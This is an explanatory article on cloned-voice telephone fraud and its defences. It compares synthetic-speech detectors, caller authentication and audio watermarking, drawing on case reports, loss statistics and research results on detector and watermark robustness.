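# Defending against cloned voices by authentication rather than detection

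## How a cloned-voice call works and what a defence must prove

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Software produces it from a recording of that person, often a very short one, and can make the voice say anything. Many uses are harmless, such as film dubbing or a replacement voice for someone who has lost theirs to illness. But people have long treated a familiar voice on the telephone as rough proof of identity, and criminals now use clones to pose as relatives, bank customers and managers.

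Benda (2026), in *Testimony of Paul Benda*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association that generative AI has made familiar scams cheaper and more convincing but has not replaced them. A defence that works only against synthetic voices therefore does not stop an impostor who uses their own voice. Some defences analyse the voice to detect whether a machine generated it. Others require proof of who is calling, or of where a recording came from, regardless of how the caller sounds.

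### From the sample to the payment

One morning in May, Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, took a call from a number she did not know. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and he played her a crying voice that she recognised as her daughter's. Over the next five hours she wired $5,400 to Mexico. Arshad (2026) recounts the case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. It includes most of the steps of a fraudulent cloned-voice call.

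The criminal first needs a sample of the voice. Social media videos are the obvious source. Another is a call that pretends to be a wrong number and records the target's replies, according to Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*. The FBI warned in June 2026 that a few seconds of speech are enough, as reported in Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress* (2026). Arshad cites a test by McAfee in which three seconds of speech produced a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. McAfee sells security software, and a match score does not measure how often a listener would be fooled, but both claims suggest that criminals can get a long enough sample without much difficulty.

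The software then clones the voice. It has already learned from many speakers how human voices vary, so it uses the sample to compute a numerical description of what is distinctive about this voice and generates new speech to match. The operator can type the words, or speak them and have the software convert one voice into the other during the call. Such tools are easy to get. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six cloning products in March 2025, and Arshad reports that four of them let its researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. Those four had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had agreed and only required the user to tick a box.

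Many fake emergency calls need only a prepared clip. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) describes short recordings in a loved one's voice, and Del Mastro heard only a few panicked phrases before the caller interrupted and did the rest of the talking himself. A clone can therefore be good enough for these calls even if it would not stay convincing through a ten-minute conversation.

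The criminal also has to decide what number the victim's telephone will show. An unknown number did not weaken the kidnapping story, because people don't expect a cartel to call from a familiar one. Caller ID spoofing, which makes a call display a number the caller has no right to use, is more useful to a caller who claims to be a bank. Spoofing works because the calling side supplies the number, and telephone companies long passed it on without checking it. The STIR/SHAKEN signing standards address this weakness. Benda cites two large banks that found that 40% of calls appearing to come from their numbers were spoofed. Because the sample is only two banks and the banking industry wants telephone companies to take more of the blame, the figure suggests only that spoofing is common.

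The caller then follows a script meant mainly to keep the victim from checking the story. Del Mastro's caller ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to get dressed and leave the house at once. In other versions, Benda says, a second criminal comes on the line as a lawyer, a doctor or a police officer, and the victim is told that the rest of the family must not know. Criminals make the story fit the victim by using names, a recent trip or a medical condition, taken from social media, obituaries or stolen data. In a survey experiment, Heiding and colleagues have examined how people decide under this sort of pressure.

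The criminal sets a deadline and picks a payment method that is hard to reverse. Del Mastro sent wires from several locations; other victims hand cash to a courier or buy cryptocurrency. The caller finally told Del Mastro that her daughter would be waiting at a grocery store. She found nobody there, rang her daughter directly and learned that she had been at work the whole time. Del Mastro does not expect to recover the money.

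### Who deceives whom

When a caller impersonates a relative, the fraud depends largely on the copied voice. The person who answers has no procedure to follow and strong reasons to hurry. But unlike most institutions, a family usually knows several other ways to reach the real person.

A scammer who calls a customer posing as their bank gains far less from cloning a voice. Hardly anyone knows the voice of the clerk in their bank's fraud department, so the scammer only has to sound calm and competent. The customer trusts the number on the display and the caller's knowledge of the account. The caller then asks for a login code, or tells the customer to move their savings to a "safe account". Benda cites a survey in which 14 large American banks identified an average of 26,196 bank-impersonation scams each in 2025, two and a half times as many as the year before. The count includes scams by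 text and social media as well as calls, whether or not a voice was synthetic.

A criminal may also call a bank and pose as a customer. The FBI's 2024 alert warns that criminals get into bank accounts by playing AI-generated audio of the account holder. The listener may be a clerk or a computer that compares the caller's voice with a voiceprint, a stored numerical summary of the customer's voice. Fear plays little part in these calls. The bank can take its time and ask for any further proof it wants, but the customer whose money is at stake is not on the line.

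A caller who impersonates a manager relies on the manager's authority. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arshad notes that the worker suspected phishing at first but dropped the suspicion because the faces and voices were right. A company can forbid its staff to pay anyone on the basis of a call, and that rule works however good the fakes become. Families seldom have such rules, but they could make them.

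### Four questions about one call

Somebody who asks whether a call is "real" may be asking any of these:

- Is this speech synthetic?
- Is this number genuine, in the sense that the caller has a right to use it?
- Is this the person claimed?
- Is this request honest?

These questions can have different answers for the same call. Suppose a man who has lost his voice to throat cancer rings his daughter from a hospital to ask for money for a bill. He types, and a program speaks in a clone of his old voice. The speech is synthetic, but the number belongs to the hospital, the caller is her father and the bill exists. A flawless detector of synthetic speech would flag this honest call. (Making synthetic speech is not in itself illegal, according to the FBI's alert.) An hour later a swindler rings her from his own mobile phone, says in his own voice that he works in the hospital's accounts office,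 and asks for the same sum. The detector would not flag his call, because the voice is human. His number is genuine too, but he is lying about who he is and why he wants the money.

Detection means judging from the sound whether speech is synthetic, and it establishes nothing else. Authentication means checking proof that a caller is who they claim to be, whatever they sound like. The proof might be a shared secret, such as a word the family agreed on in advance, or it might come from a call-back, which means ending the call and ringing the supposed caller on a number already known to be theirs. Provenance is information attached to audio that shows where it came from or how it was made. A cloning company can mark its output as synthetic, and a broadcaster can sign its recordings. Such marks are informative when present, but the listener learns little from a missing one because a criminal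 can choose tools that leave none.

Checking the number authenticates the telephone line but not the caller, so a thief holding the daughter's phone would pass the check.

Honesty is the hardest of the four to test. Benda describes criminals who coach bank customers to lie about the purpose of a payment and to distrust the employee who is trying to stop it. Such a customer has a human voice, calls from the right number and is who she says she is, so the payment may still be fraudulent even if the bank has authenticated her perfectly. In the kidnapping call, by contrast, proof about the person was almost all Del Mastro needed. Once she knew that her daughter was at work, there was no ransom to pay, and it no longer mattered how the criminals had made the voice.

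### Error rates and digital signatures

A detector typically gives each recording a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it raises the alarm. A false alarm is human speech that the detector flags as synthetic. A miss is synthetic speech that it lets through. If a higher score means "more likely synthetic" and the threshold is t, then

false-alarm rate = P(score ≥ t, given human speech)

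miss rate = P(score < t, given synthetic speech)

Raising t gives fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the opposite. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the false-alarm rate and the miss rate are equal. At that setting, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% wrongly flags 5 in every 100 human recordings and misses 5 in every 100 clones. Researchers use the same measure for voiceprint systems, where a false alarm means turning away the true customer and a miss means letting an impostor in.

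The equal error rate is useful for comparing systems, but it applies only to the recordings in the test, which may be cleaner than a telephone line or come from older cloning software. It also doesn't account for how rare clones are. If 100 of 100,000 calls use a cloned voice, a detector that errs 5% of the time in both directions catches 95 of the clones but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine calls, so fewer than 2 in every 100 alarms are right. (These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.) Anyone who uses such a detector on ordinary calls will want a much stricter threshold than the one behind the equal error rate, and will miss more clones as a result.

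Authentication and provenance often rely on digital signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one private and publishes the other. A program combines the private key with the data, such as a recording, or a telephone number and the time of the call, to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the data. The check fails if even one digit of the data changes, and without the private key nobody should be able to compute a valid signature in a practical amount of time.

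A valid signature shows that somebody who had the private key signed exactly this data. It does not show whether the data are true or who holds the key, so a trusted body has to vouch for the holder's identity in a certificate. A criminal can also copy an old message and its signature, so a system for live calls has to sign the time and reject old messages. Someone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures for any data.

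### What the official loss figures count

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). They lost nearly $1 billion of that to people posing as businesses, with bank impersonators taking the most, and about $920 million to people posing as government. In testimony to Congress, the FTC said it had received more than a million imposter reports, out of 3 million fraud reports. The totals include scams that arrived by text, email, social media and search results as well as by telephone, and they do not count cloned-voice scams separately.

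The FBI runs its own complaint centre and sorts cases differently. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from all internet crime at $20.9 billion. Government impersonation accounts for $798 million of that, up from $406 million a year earlier (MeriTalk, 2026). Fraud through business email and similar channels, which includes most cases of someone posing as a manager, accounts for just over $3 billion. The FBI's and the FTC's totals should not be added together, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies and some losses may be counted in both.

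For the first time, the FBI also labelled complaints as "AI Related", and it counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. The label means only that a complaint mentions artificial intelligence, so the total covers much more than cloned voices. About 70% of the money, $632 million, was lost to investment fraud, where the AI may be a chatbot or a fake celebrity advertisement. The complaints closest to the Del Mastro case are "distress" scams, for which victims claimed a little over $5 million, roughly one dollar in every four thousand of all the losses the FBI counted. The $5 million is probably far too low. A parent who hears a few seconds of sobbing cannot tell a clone from an actress, and a parent who never suspects AI will not mention it. The FBI notes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how much AI was involved.

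Most victims are missing from these tables. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults funded by banks, telephone companies and technology firms, only 13% of victims had told the FTC or federal law enforcement. Gallup estimated losses to all scams in 2025 at about $68 billion, more than four times the FTC's total. Arshad reports that respondents said AI or a deepfake played a part in 12% of the scams. Only about a tenth of those surveyed described a scam in their household, so that percentage is based on about sixty cases, and it includes faked pictures and video as well as voices. Fifteen percent of the scams in the survey began with a phone call.

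## Detecting synthetic speech by ear and by machine

Listening experiments suggest that many people would not notice a cloned voice. In the largest, an online game, players heard one clip at a time, replayed it as often as they liked and marked it real or fake. Müller and Choong (2026) analysed 35,532 such judgments by 1,768 people in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. About half the clips were genuine, and the rest came from 138 programs that turn text into speech or one voice into another.

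Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, only slightly fewer than the 72.9% in a 2021 study that used the same game. Their accuracy on genuine speech fell much further, from 72.7% to 64.1%, so they called more than a third of real recordings fake. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown suspicious of recorded speech in general. That may well be right, but two of the three collections that supplied the genuine clips came out after the 2021 study, so part of the fall may come from recordings that are harder to judge.

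Players' success at spotting fakes also varied widely by generator. They caught 75.4% of the clips from one older family of programs but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. They caught 65.9% of the clips from autoregressive generators, which build speech piece by piece, as a chatbot builds text. Criminals can easily get both of these harder kinds. The game showed easy fakes less often than hard ones, which somewhat lowers the average for fakes. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, a speech-synthesis company whose product was among the commercial generators in the game. Such a company has reason to welcome a finding that commercial voices are the hardest to spot.

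Players improved slightly with practice, scoring 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than fifteen, but they soon stopped improving. The game also gave them the right answer after every clip, which doesn't happen on a telephone call, and the people who kept playing may have been better to begin with. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

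Most such studies use neutral sentences. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the openings of four fraud calls, about a bank, a tax debt, a lottery and a prize. Two men and two AI voices delivered them, once calmly and once urgently. Twenty-two people judged the sixteen clips and were right 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

It would be odd if listeners really had it backwards, and they probably did not. They could answer "unsure", and the researchers counted that as wrong. A better guide is the sensitivity measure d′:

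d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of AI clips that a listener calls AI, F is the share of human clips that the same listener calls AI, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If H and F are equal, d′ is zero and the listener is guessing. In this experiment d′ was near zero. The exact figure means little because there were only 22 listeners and four voices, and the AI voices were stock voices, not clones. The listeners' reasons are more useful. They took an "um", a pause or a show of emotion as a sign of a human speaker, but Bhatti and colleagues had written the same hesitations into the script for both the human and the AI voices.

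Listeners sometimes err towards trust rather than suspicion. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, they leaned towards calling clones human. People answering the telephone usually have no reason to doubt what they hear, unlike players of a game who know that half the clips are fake.

### Hearing the right person

A mother who hears what seems to be her daughter on the phone asks herself whether it is her daughter, not whether the speech is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two questions separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned 220 speakers with the commercial service ElevenLabs and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without telling them that any voice might be artificial. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two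 different people with similar voices, the median listener called them the same person only 11% of the time, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to every pair. A second group of 300 people, asked whether single clips were real or AI-generated, correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found clones less convincing. Its 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures. They accepted a clone as the same speaker in 59% of judgments, two genuine recordings of one speaker in 69%, and recordings of two different speakers in 26%. The genuine recordings came from different interviews, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. The ten-point gap between clones and genuine recordings is therefore a fairer measure of the clones than the 41% of judgments in which they failed.

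Neither experiment reproduces a call from a relative. Barrington and colleagues used strangers' voices, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials the listener did not correctly name the first speaker. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite suggests that people match familiar voices more accurately, so a parent might do better. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants correctly judged a clone of the voice of a university professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

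Barrington and colleagues found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, and they suggest that a suspicious listener ask the caller open-ended questions to start a conversation. This is sensible advice for a caller who will talk, but it would not have helped Del Mastro, whose caller had ordered her not to speak. Barrington and colleagues also note that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, and that people on a real call may pay it less attention.

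### How a detector reaches a score

A machine detector must rely on the sound alone, unless the cloning company has added a watermark that software can find. Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, built a detector small enough to run in a web browser. Its design is typical of current detectors but simpler than most.

A detector's input is a waveform, a series of air pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second. Detectors usually process about four seconds at a time. The raw measurements are a poor basis for a decision because they come out quite different when the same person says the same word twice.

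The waveform therefore goes first into a self-supervised speech model. Such a model is trained on a very large quantity of ordinary, unlabelled speech to predict hidden parts of a recording from the rest. To do this well, it has to represent a great deal about how speech sounds. Pascu and colleagues used a wav2vec 2.0 model with 310 million adjustable numbers, most of them in 24 layers that process the sound in sequence. Each layer turns every brief moment of the recording into a list of numbers, called features. Averaging these over the clip gives one list, h.

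A classifier then turns h into a score. Pascu and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest there is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, which it compares with the threshold. It learns the weights from clips that people have labelled real or fake. By the researchers' count, this stage has only 769 numbers to learn, and they left the speech model itself unchanged.

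Pascu and colleagues found that their classifier worked better with most of the speech model removed. They trained it on ASVspoof 2019, a widely used collection of real and synthetic speech, and tested it on six other collections. The equal error rate averaged 16.9% with features from the model's last layer and 8.4% with features from the seventh. The lower figure is slightly optimistic because they chose the best layer after seeing the test results. Earlier layers seem to keep more of the fine acoustic detail in which generators leave traces, while later ones carry more about what was said. The shortened model is also fast enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the audio can stay on the user's device.

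A classifier trained to detect synthetic speech learns whatever separates the fake clips from the real ones in its training data, which may not be a general feature of synthetic speech. If the real clips contain microphone hiss and the fakes do not, it can learn to rely on the hiss. It will then be very accurate on similar clips, but not on fakes from a generator that adds hiss.

### Generators that were not in the training data

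King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, names two fundamental problems in the field: speech from a new kind of generator, and the fact that every detector flags some genuine speech. King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, describes a change in generators that suggests why the first problem keeps returning. Many older programs produced a sort of average of the ways a sentence could be spoken. Newer ones pick one of those ways at random, and the result is closer to what a person might say. A detector that relied on unnaturally smooth speech would lose its main clue.

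In *DeepFense*, the widest test of the problem, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) built 96 detectors, one for every combination of four speech models, four classifiers and six training collections, and ran each on 13 test collections. The choice of classifier hardly mattered, with average equal error rates between 30.3% and 31.1%. The speech model mattered more, with averages from 25.5% to 33.6%, and the training collection mattered most. Detectors trained on one Chinese collection averaged 50.8%, about the same as random guessing. The best detector averaged 17.16%.

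Detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an equal error rate of 1.8% on the test portion of the same collection. The rate was 44.9% on CodecFake, a collection of fakes made with neural audio codecs, which many recent generators use. Training on CodecFake lowered the rate to 8.6%, so the newer fakes do contain traces that a detector can learn to find from examples. The browser detector's 8.4% came from six collections that were new to it, but CodecFake was not among them, so that figure does not show how well it would detect the fakes in CodecFake.

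Thani, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, found a similar drop with just two collections. Their detector was about 95% accurate when training and test clips came from the same collection. A basic version trained on one collection and tested on the other was 52% accurate. Using unlabelled clips from the second collection to adjust the features statistically raised accuracy to about 63%.

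Equal error rates make even these results look better than they would be in use, because finding the threshold behind them requires knowing which test clips are fake, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold beforehand. Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026), in *ICLAD*, fixed the threshold of a strong detector at 0.5. The detector correctly classified 86.8% of clips from a studio collection, 69.1% from a collection of celebrity and political recordings found online, and 50% from two further collections of realistic fakes. On one of those two, the pattern of scores implies that the detector gave nearly every clip the same label. The genuine and fake scores had both shifted and now lay on the same side of a threshold that had once separated them.

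As a remedy, Chou and colleagues send unfamiliar clips to a general-purpose audio model, together with labelled examples that sound similar, and ask it to reason about the differences. On the collection where the older detector had done worst, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 66.8%, but the method needed examples from the same collection to reach that figure. On the other difficult collection it reached only 55%. Two of the three researchers work for Reality Defender, which sells detection.

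Detectors also make more errors on some groups of speakers than on others. In tests by El Kheir and colleagues, one detector built on the best speech model and trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an equal error rate of 25.7% for women and 18.3% for men. After training on CodecFake, in which about four-fifths of the clips are female voices, all five detectors they examined did slightly worse on men. Detectors trained on CodecFake also did much worse on some languages than on others, and German was the hardest, with equal error rates of 29% to 36%. A bank that bought a detector because of its English test results could turn away German-speaking customers.

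### Telephone lines and distressed voices

A traditional telephone channel carries sound between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz. It cuts off everything higher, including much of the range where some generators leave their clearest traces. A codec then compresses the remaining audio for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. Compression removes details that listeners do not miss but that a detector may depend on.

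Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured the effect of compression on a simple detector that used 36 hand-picked properties of the sound. Its equal error rate was 9.5% on clean audio and 23.5% when the test clips had gone through codecs absent from its training. The equal error rate of a second version, which used only four measurements of the first formant (the lowest resonance of the vocal tract), rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. The increase was smaller because the second version was already less accurate on clean audio, and the two performed almost equally on compressed audio.

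Newer neural codecs rebuild speech with the same sort of machinery that generators use, so an honest caller's voice can arrive with machine-made traces in it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found more errors as codecs compressed harder, and two of the codecs mainly caused genuine speech to be flagged as fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports sharp drops in performance even for otherwise robust detectors. The most fragile were those trained on codec-processed fakes, because they mistook codec traces for signs of a fake. Codec-based fakes were also the best training material in the tests by El Kheir and colleagues, so the training that helps most against new generators may be a liability once telephone networks adopt neural codecs.

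*SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed for the telephone from the start. It is meant to run on cheap hardware inside the network and inspect calls as they pass, and it uses hand-designed measurements instead of a self-supervised speech model. The detector was tested on 8,000 clips passed through a simulated telephone line, with 8,000 samples a second and the compression that landlines use. Its equal error rate was 5.05%, which is very good for telephone sound by the standards of this field.

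But the fakes came from six generators in ASVspoof 2019, all of which were also in the training data. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and leave unseen generators to future work. They did include a component meant to catch such generators, which learns only from genuine speech and flags whatever deviates from it, but on its own it had an equal error rate of 43.18%. The 5.05% is best read as evidence that speech sent over a telephone line retains enough information for a detector to recognise generators it was trained on. It does not show how well the detector would catch a clone made with this year's tools.

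An independent test on telephone audio may soon be available. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about one vendor's success on clean recordings, reports that the Podonos leaderboard has released telephone versions of its 4,524 clips, but that no telephone results have appeared yet. The organisers keep the labels hidden, do not reveal which codec they applied to which clip, and score every product at its default threshold. These rules remove most of the ways laboratory testing can overstate a product's accuracy.

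In calls about emergencies, the speaker is also upset. Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, compared speech that keeps one emotion throughout with speech that changes emotion partway. They set the thresholds of seven detectors on the steady speech and kept them fixed. In clips based on emotional monologues from online videos, a change of emotion raised every detector's rate of missed fakes, by 9.7 to 25.3 percentage points. In genuine conversations between two people, it raised the false alarm rate by up to 24.4 points.

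The two researchers work for Reality Defender. The detectors were trained only on ASVspoof 2019 and were often close to guessing on this material even without a change of emotion, so the exact numbers probably would not carry over to a current product. In a stricter comparison, with the same speakers and sentences, misses rose much less, by 6.8 and 4.3 points for two of the detectors. Both errors are still bad for a family, because a detector may miss a cloned daughter who goes from calm to sobbing and may flag a real daughter who has just been in a car crash.

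### How often an alarm is right

The earlier example of rare clones and frequent false alarms follows a general formula. Let π be the share of calls that are synthetic, d the share of synthetic calls that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine calls that it flags by mistake. Then

P(synthetic, given an alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

No good estimate exists of π, the share of calls that are synthetic. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, write that systems flagged roughly one banking call in 750 as potentially fraudulent. That rate is probably too high for clones, because the flagged calls may include legitimate calls and fraud committed without synthetic speech, but it will serve as a starting point. If 1,000 of 750,000 calls are synthetic, a detector with SENTRY's laboratory error rate of about 5% would catch 950 clones and flag 37,450 genuine calls,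 so about 2.5% of its alarms would be correct.

The answer depends heavily on π. This table shows the percentage of alarms that are correct when d = 1 − f, for error rates of 1% (optimistic), 5% (as in the example), and 17% (roughly the average across collections for El Kheir and colleagues' best detector).

| Synthetic calls | 1% error | 5% error | 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 68% | 35% |
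| 1 in 100 | 50% | 16% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 750 | 12% | 2.5% | 0.65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.19% | 0.05% |

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. At 5% error, it multiplies the odds that a call is synthetic by d/f = 0.95/0.05 = 19, whatever the odds were before. If they start at 1 to 749, they rise only to about 1 to 39. But if the call is already suspicious, say because it comes from an unknown number and the caller demands money, the same alarm can be decisive. This is why the top row of the table looks much better than the bottom one, and why it makes sense to run a detector on selected calls or combine it with other evidence.

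If one call in 750 is synthetic, a detector that catches 95% of clones can flag no more than about one genuine call in 790 for half its alarms to be correct. None of the telephone results above comes near that rate, so a threshold strict enough to reach it would miss many more clones.

Human listeners do far worse by the same calculation. The players in Müller and Choong's game caught 71.2% of fakes and flagged 35.9% of genuine clips as fake. If people judged ordinary calls with the same accuracy, and one call in 750 were synthetic, about one in 380 of the calls they flagged would be fake.

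The absence of an alarm needs to be interpreted with the same care. Suppose a suspicious call has a 10% chance of being synthetic. If the detector misses 5% of synthetic voices, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 0.6%, which is reassuring about the voice but doesn't rule out a human impostor. If the criminal uses a generator that is new to the detector and the miss rate is 45%, the chance falls only to 5%. The person taking the call cannot know which miss rate applies.

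### Detectors in live calls

Even so, detection, unlike the alternatives, requires no action from the person called. A code word protects only a family that has agreed on one, and a call-back protects only someone with the presence of mind to hang up. A detector could run on every call, including calls to people who have never heard of voice cloning, and would work even when the person called is frightened.

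Automated detection is also more accurate than the human ear, at least on recordings. Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the game, and it was right 94.5% of the time, against 68.7% for the players. It did worst on clips from autoregressive generators, where it scored 83.7% and the players 65.9%. The comparison somewhat favors the detector, because none of the clips had been through a telephone line and its training may have included output from some of the same generators. It was trained partly on public data, and the fake clips came largely from public collections. Even so, the gap is more than 25 points, so the detector's accuracy could fall a good deal before it matched the players'.

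Speed and privacy look like solvable problems. Barrington and colleagues observed in 2025 that detection tools mostly analysed recordings after the event, and that monitoring live calls would raise serious privacy concerns. Pascu and colleagues' browser detector shows that the analysis can stay on the user's device, although they made it for journalists checking clips, not for telephone calls. SENTRY's final decision step takes 220 billionths of a second, but the caller must first speak long enough to be measured, and Banerjee and colleagues did not report how long that is. That length matters because the cloned voice in a kidnapping call may be on the line for only a few seconds.

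The response to an alarm matters as much as the error rate. SENTRY can log a call, challenge it or cut it off. If a bank cut off every flagged call in the example above, it would hang up on 37,450 genuine customers to stop 950 clones. If it asked flagged callers for one more piece of proof instead, about 5% of all callers would face an extra question, including 95% of the clones. At a minute each, the questions would take 640 hours of staff time for 750,000 calls, which a large bank might consider small. The detector would then only select which callers to question, and the extra proof would establish who is genuine. Banks that identify customers by voiceprint can add a synthetic-speech check and use it in the same way.

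A household has no such procedure. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine calls, someone who gets ten calls a day would see a false warning about every other day, and would probably soon stop reading the warnings. A telephone that warned only when the caller also asked for money would interrupt far less often, but it would have to analyze what callers say as well as how they sound.

Results from actual use are scarce. Goldstein and Sattar, who both work for a fraud-detection company, write that banks are exploring real-time voice analysis as one layer among several, usually alongside behavioural signals and transaction details. They concede that systems that do well in the laboratory often lose accuracy on everyday calls, which have background noise and compression, and that front-line staff find many of the models hard to interpret. They also warn that some criminals use generative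 AI to test or get around voice-detection systems. They give no false-alarm or miss rate from any bank's live calls.

A bank can count its detector's false alarms by following up the calls that were flagged. It cannot count misses the same way, because a clone that passed unnoticed looks like any other call until a customer complains, and even then nobody may realise that the voice was synthetic. The bank could instead place test calls using clones of its own staff's voices, made with generators that the detector's vendor has not seen, and count how many get through.

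## Watermarks and signed recordings

A company that sells voice-cloning software can mark its output as synthetic by adding a watermark, a faint pattern that listeners cannot hear but a matching program can find. Looking for a known pattern is easier than judging whether unmarked speech is synthetic. Publishers of genuine recordings can digitally sign them so that anyone can check where they came from. Both methods suit files better than telephone calls.

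### How AudioSeal marks speech

AudioSeal, which Meta's researchers introduced in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), is the scheme that later ones usually measure themselves against. It consists of two neural networks, a generator and a detector, trained together. The generator takes finished speech x and computes a quiet signal w of the same length. The marked speech is simply the sum:

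x_w = x + w

The developers train the generator to add a signal that the detector can find easily but a person cannot hear. These aims conflict because a louder mark is easier both to detect and to hear. The developers rely on auditory masking, in which loud sounds tend to hide quieter ones close to them in pitch and time, so the generator can put more of the mark where the speech is loud. During training, they also distort the marked speech with noise, filters, MP3 compression and other processing before the detector receives it, so the generator learns to put the mark where it will remain detectable after ordinary processing.

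The detector outputs the probability that the watermark is present in each audio sample, at 16,000 samples per second. A program can count how many probabilities exceed 0.5 and raise an alarm if the share is high enough. Because each probability belongs to one instant, the output also shows where the mark begins and ends, which would expose a single cloned sentence in an otherwise genuine recording. The mark can also carry a 16-bit message, which has 65,536 possible values, enough to identify the model or version that produced the speech.

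### Compression, loudspeakers and deliberate removal

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested AudioSeal on 1,000 recordings, with the threshold set so that 1% of unmarked recordings raised a false alarm. The table shows the percentage of marked recordings that the detector caught after each treatment. The last column is for a new watermark that Juvela trained to withstand two neural codecs, Mimi and SNAC.

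| Treatment | AudioSeal | New watermark |
|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kbps | 100% | 87.2% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 100% | 92.4% |
| Removal of sound above 4 kHz | 100% | 69.4% |
| Simulated room echo | 81.7% | 25.4% |
| EnCodec (neural), 6 kbps | 62.7% | 97.9% |
| Mimi (neural) | 1.3% | 83.6% |
| NanoCodec (neural) | 0.9% | 77.2% |

Mimi and NanoCodec erased AudioSeal's mark completely, reducing its detection rate to about 1%, the rate expected for unmarked speech. The new watermark survives these codecs much better but performs poorly with echo, and passing speech through two randomly chosen neural codecs in a row cut its detection rate to 50.9%.

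Other recent schemes watermark speech as the generator produces it. An autoregressive generator repeatedly picks the next piece of sound from a list, and the scheme makes some pieces slightly more likely to be picked. The resulting pattern is part of the speech itself rather than being added afterward. In 12 of 14 combinations of generator and codec, the watermark in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) was still detectable in more than half of clips after eight passes through an unfamiliar neural codec.

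There is less evidence from telephone lines, and removing everything above 4 kHz imitates only part of what a line does to speech. In *CallShield*, Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) consider AudioSeal and three similar schemes unsuitable for live calls because they need more than a second of sound at more than 8,000 samples per second. The length requirement matters less for a clone, which the cloning company can mark before the call begins, but the sampling rate is a more serious obstacle. Rabhi and colleagues built a watermark for 8,000 samples per second that carries one bit every 40 milliseconds. Their detector read 98% of the bits correctly on clean speech and over 90% under common telephone distortions. But a few wrong bits spoil a message, and even on clean speech only 67% of messages arrived without an error.

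A detector that only has to determine whether a watermark is present can pool evidence over time. In *Robust spread spectrum speech watermarking using linear prediction and deep spectral shaping*, Looney and Gaubitch reduced speech to telephone bandwidth and compressed it to 8 kbps. Their best detector had an equal error rate of 30% on a single 20-millisecond slice. When it pooled 30 slices (0.6 seconds of speech), it made 86% fewer errors than a standard detector using the same slices. The few phrases in a kidnapping call might therefore be long enough, although this detector was trained on the same compression used in the test. Resemble AI, which sells its own watermark, states in *The Sovereign Frontline* that the watermark survives two telephone codecs and several carriers in succession. An independent test would be stronger evidence.

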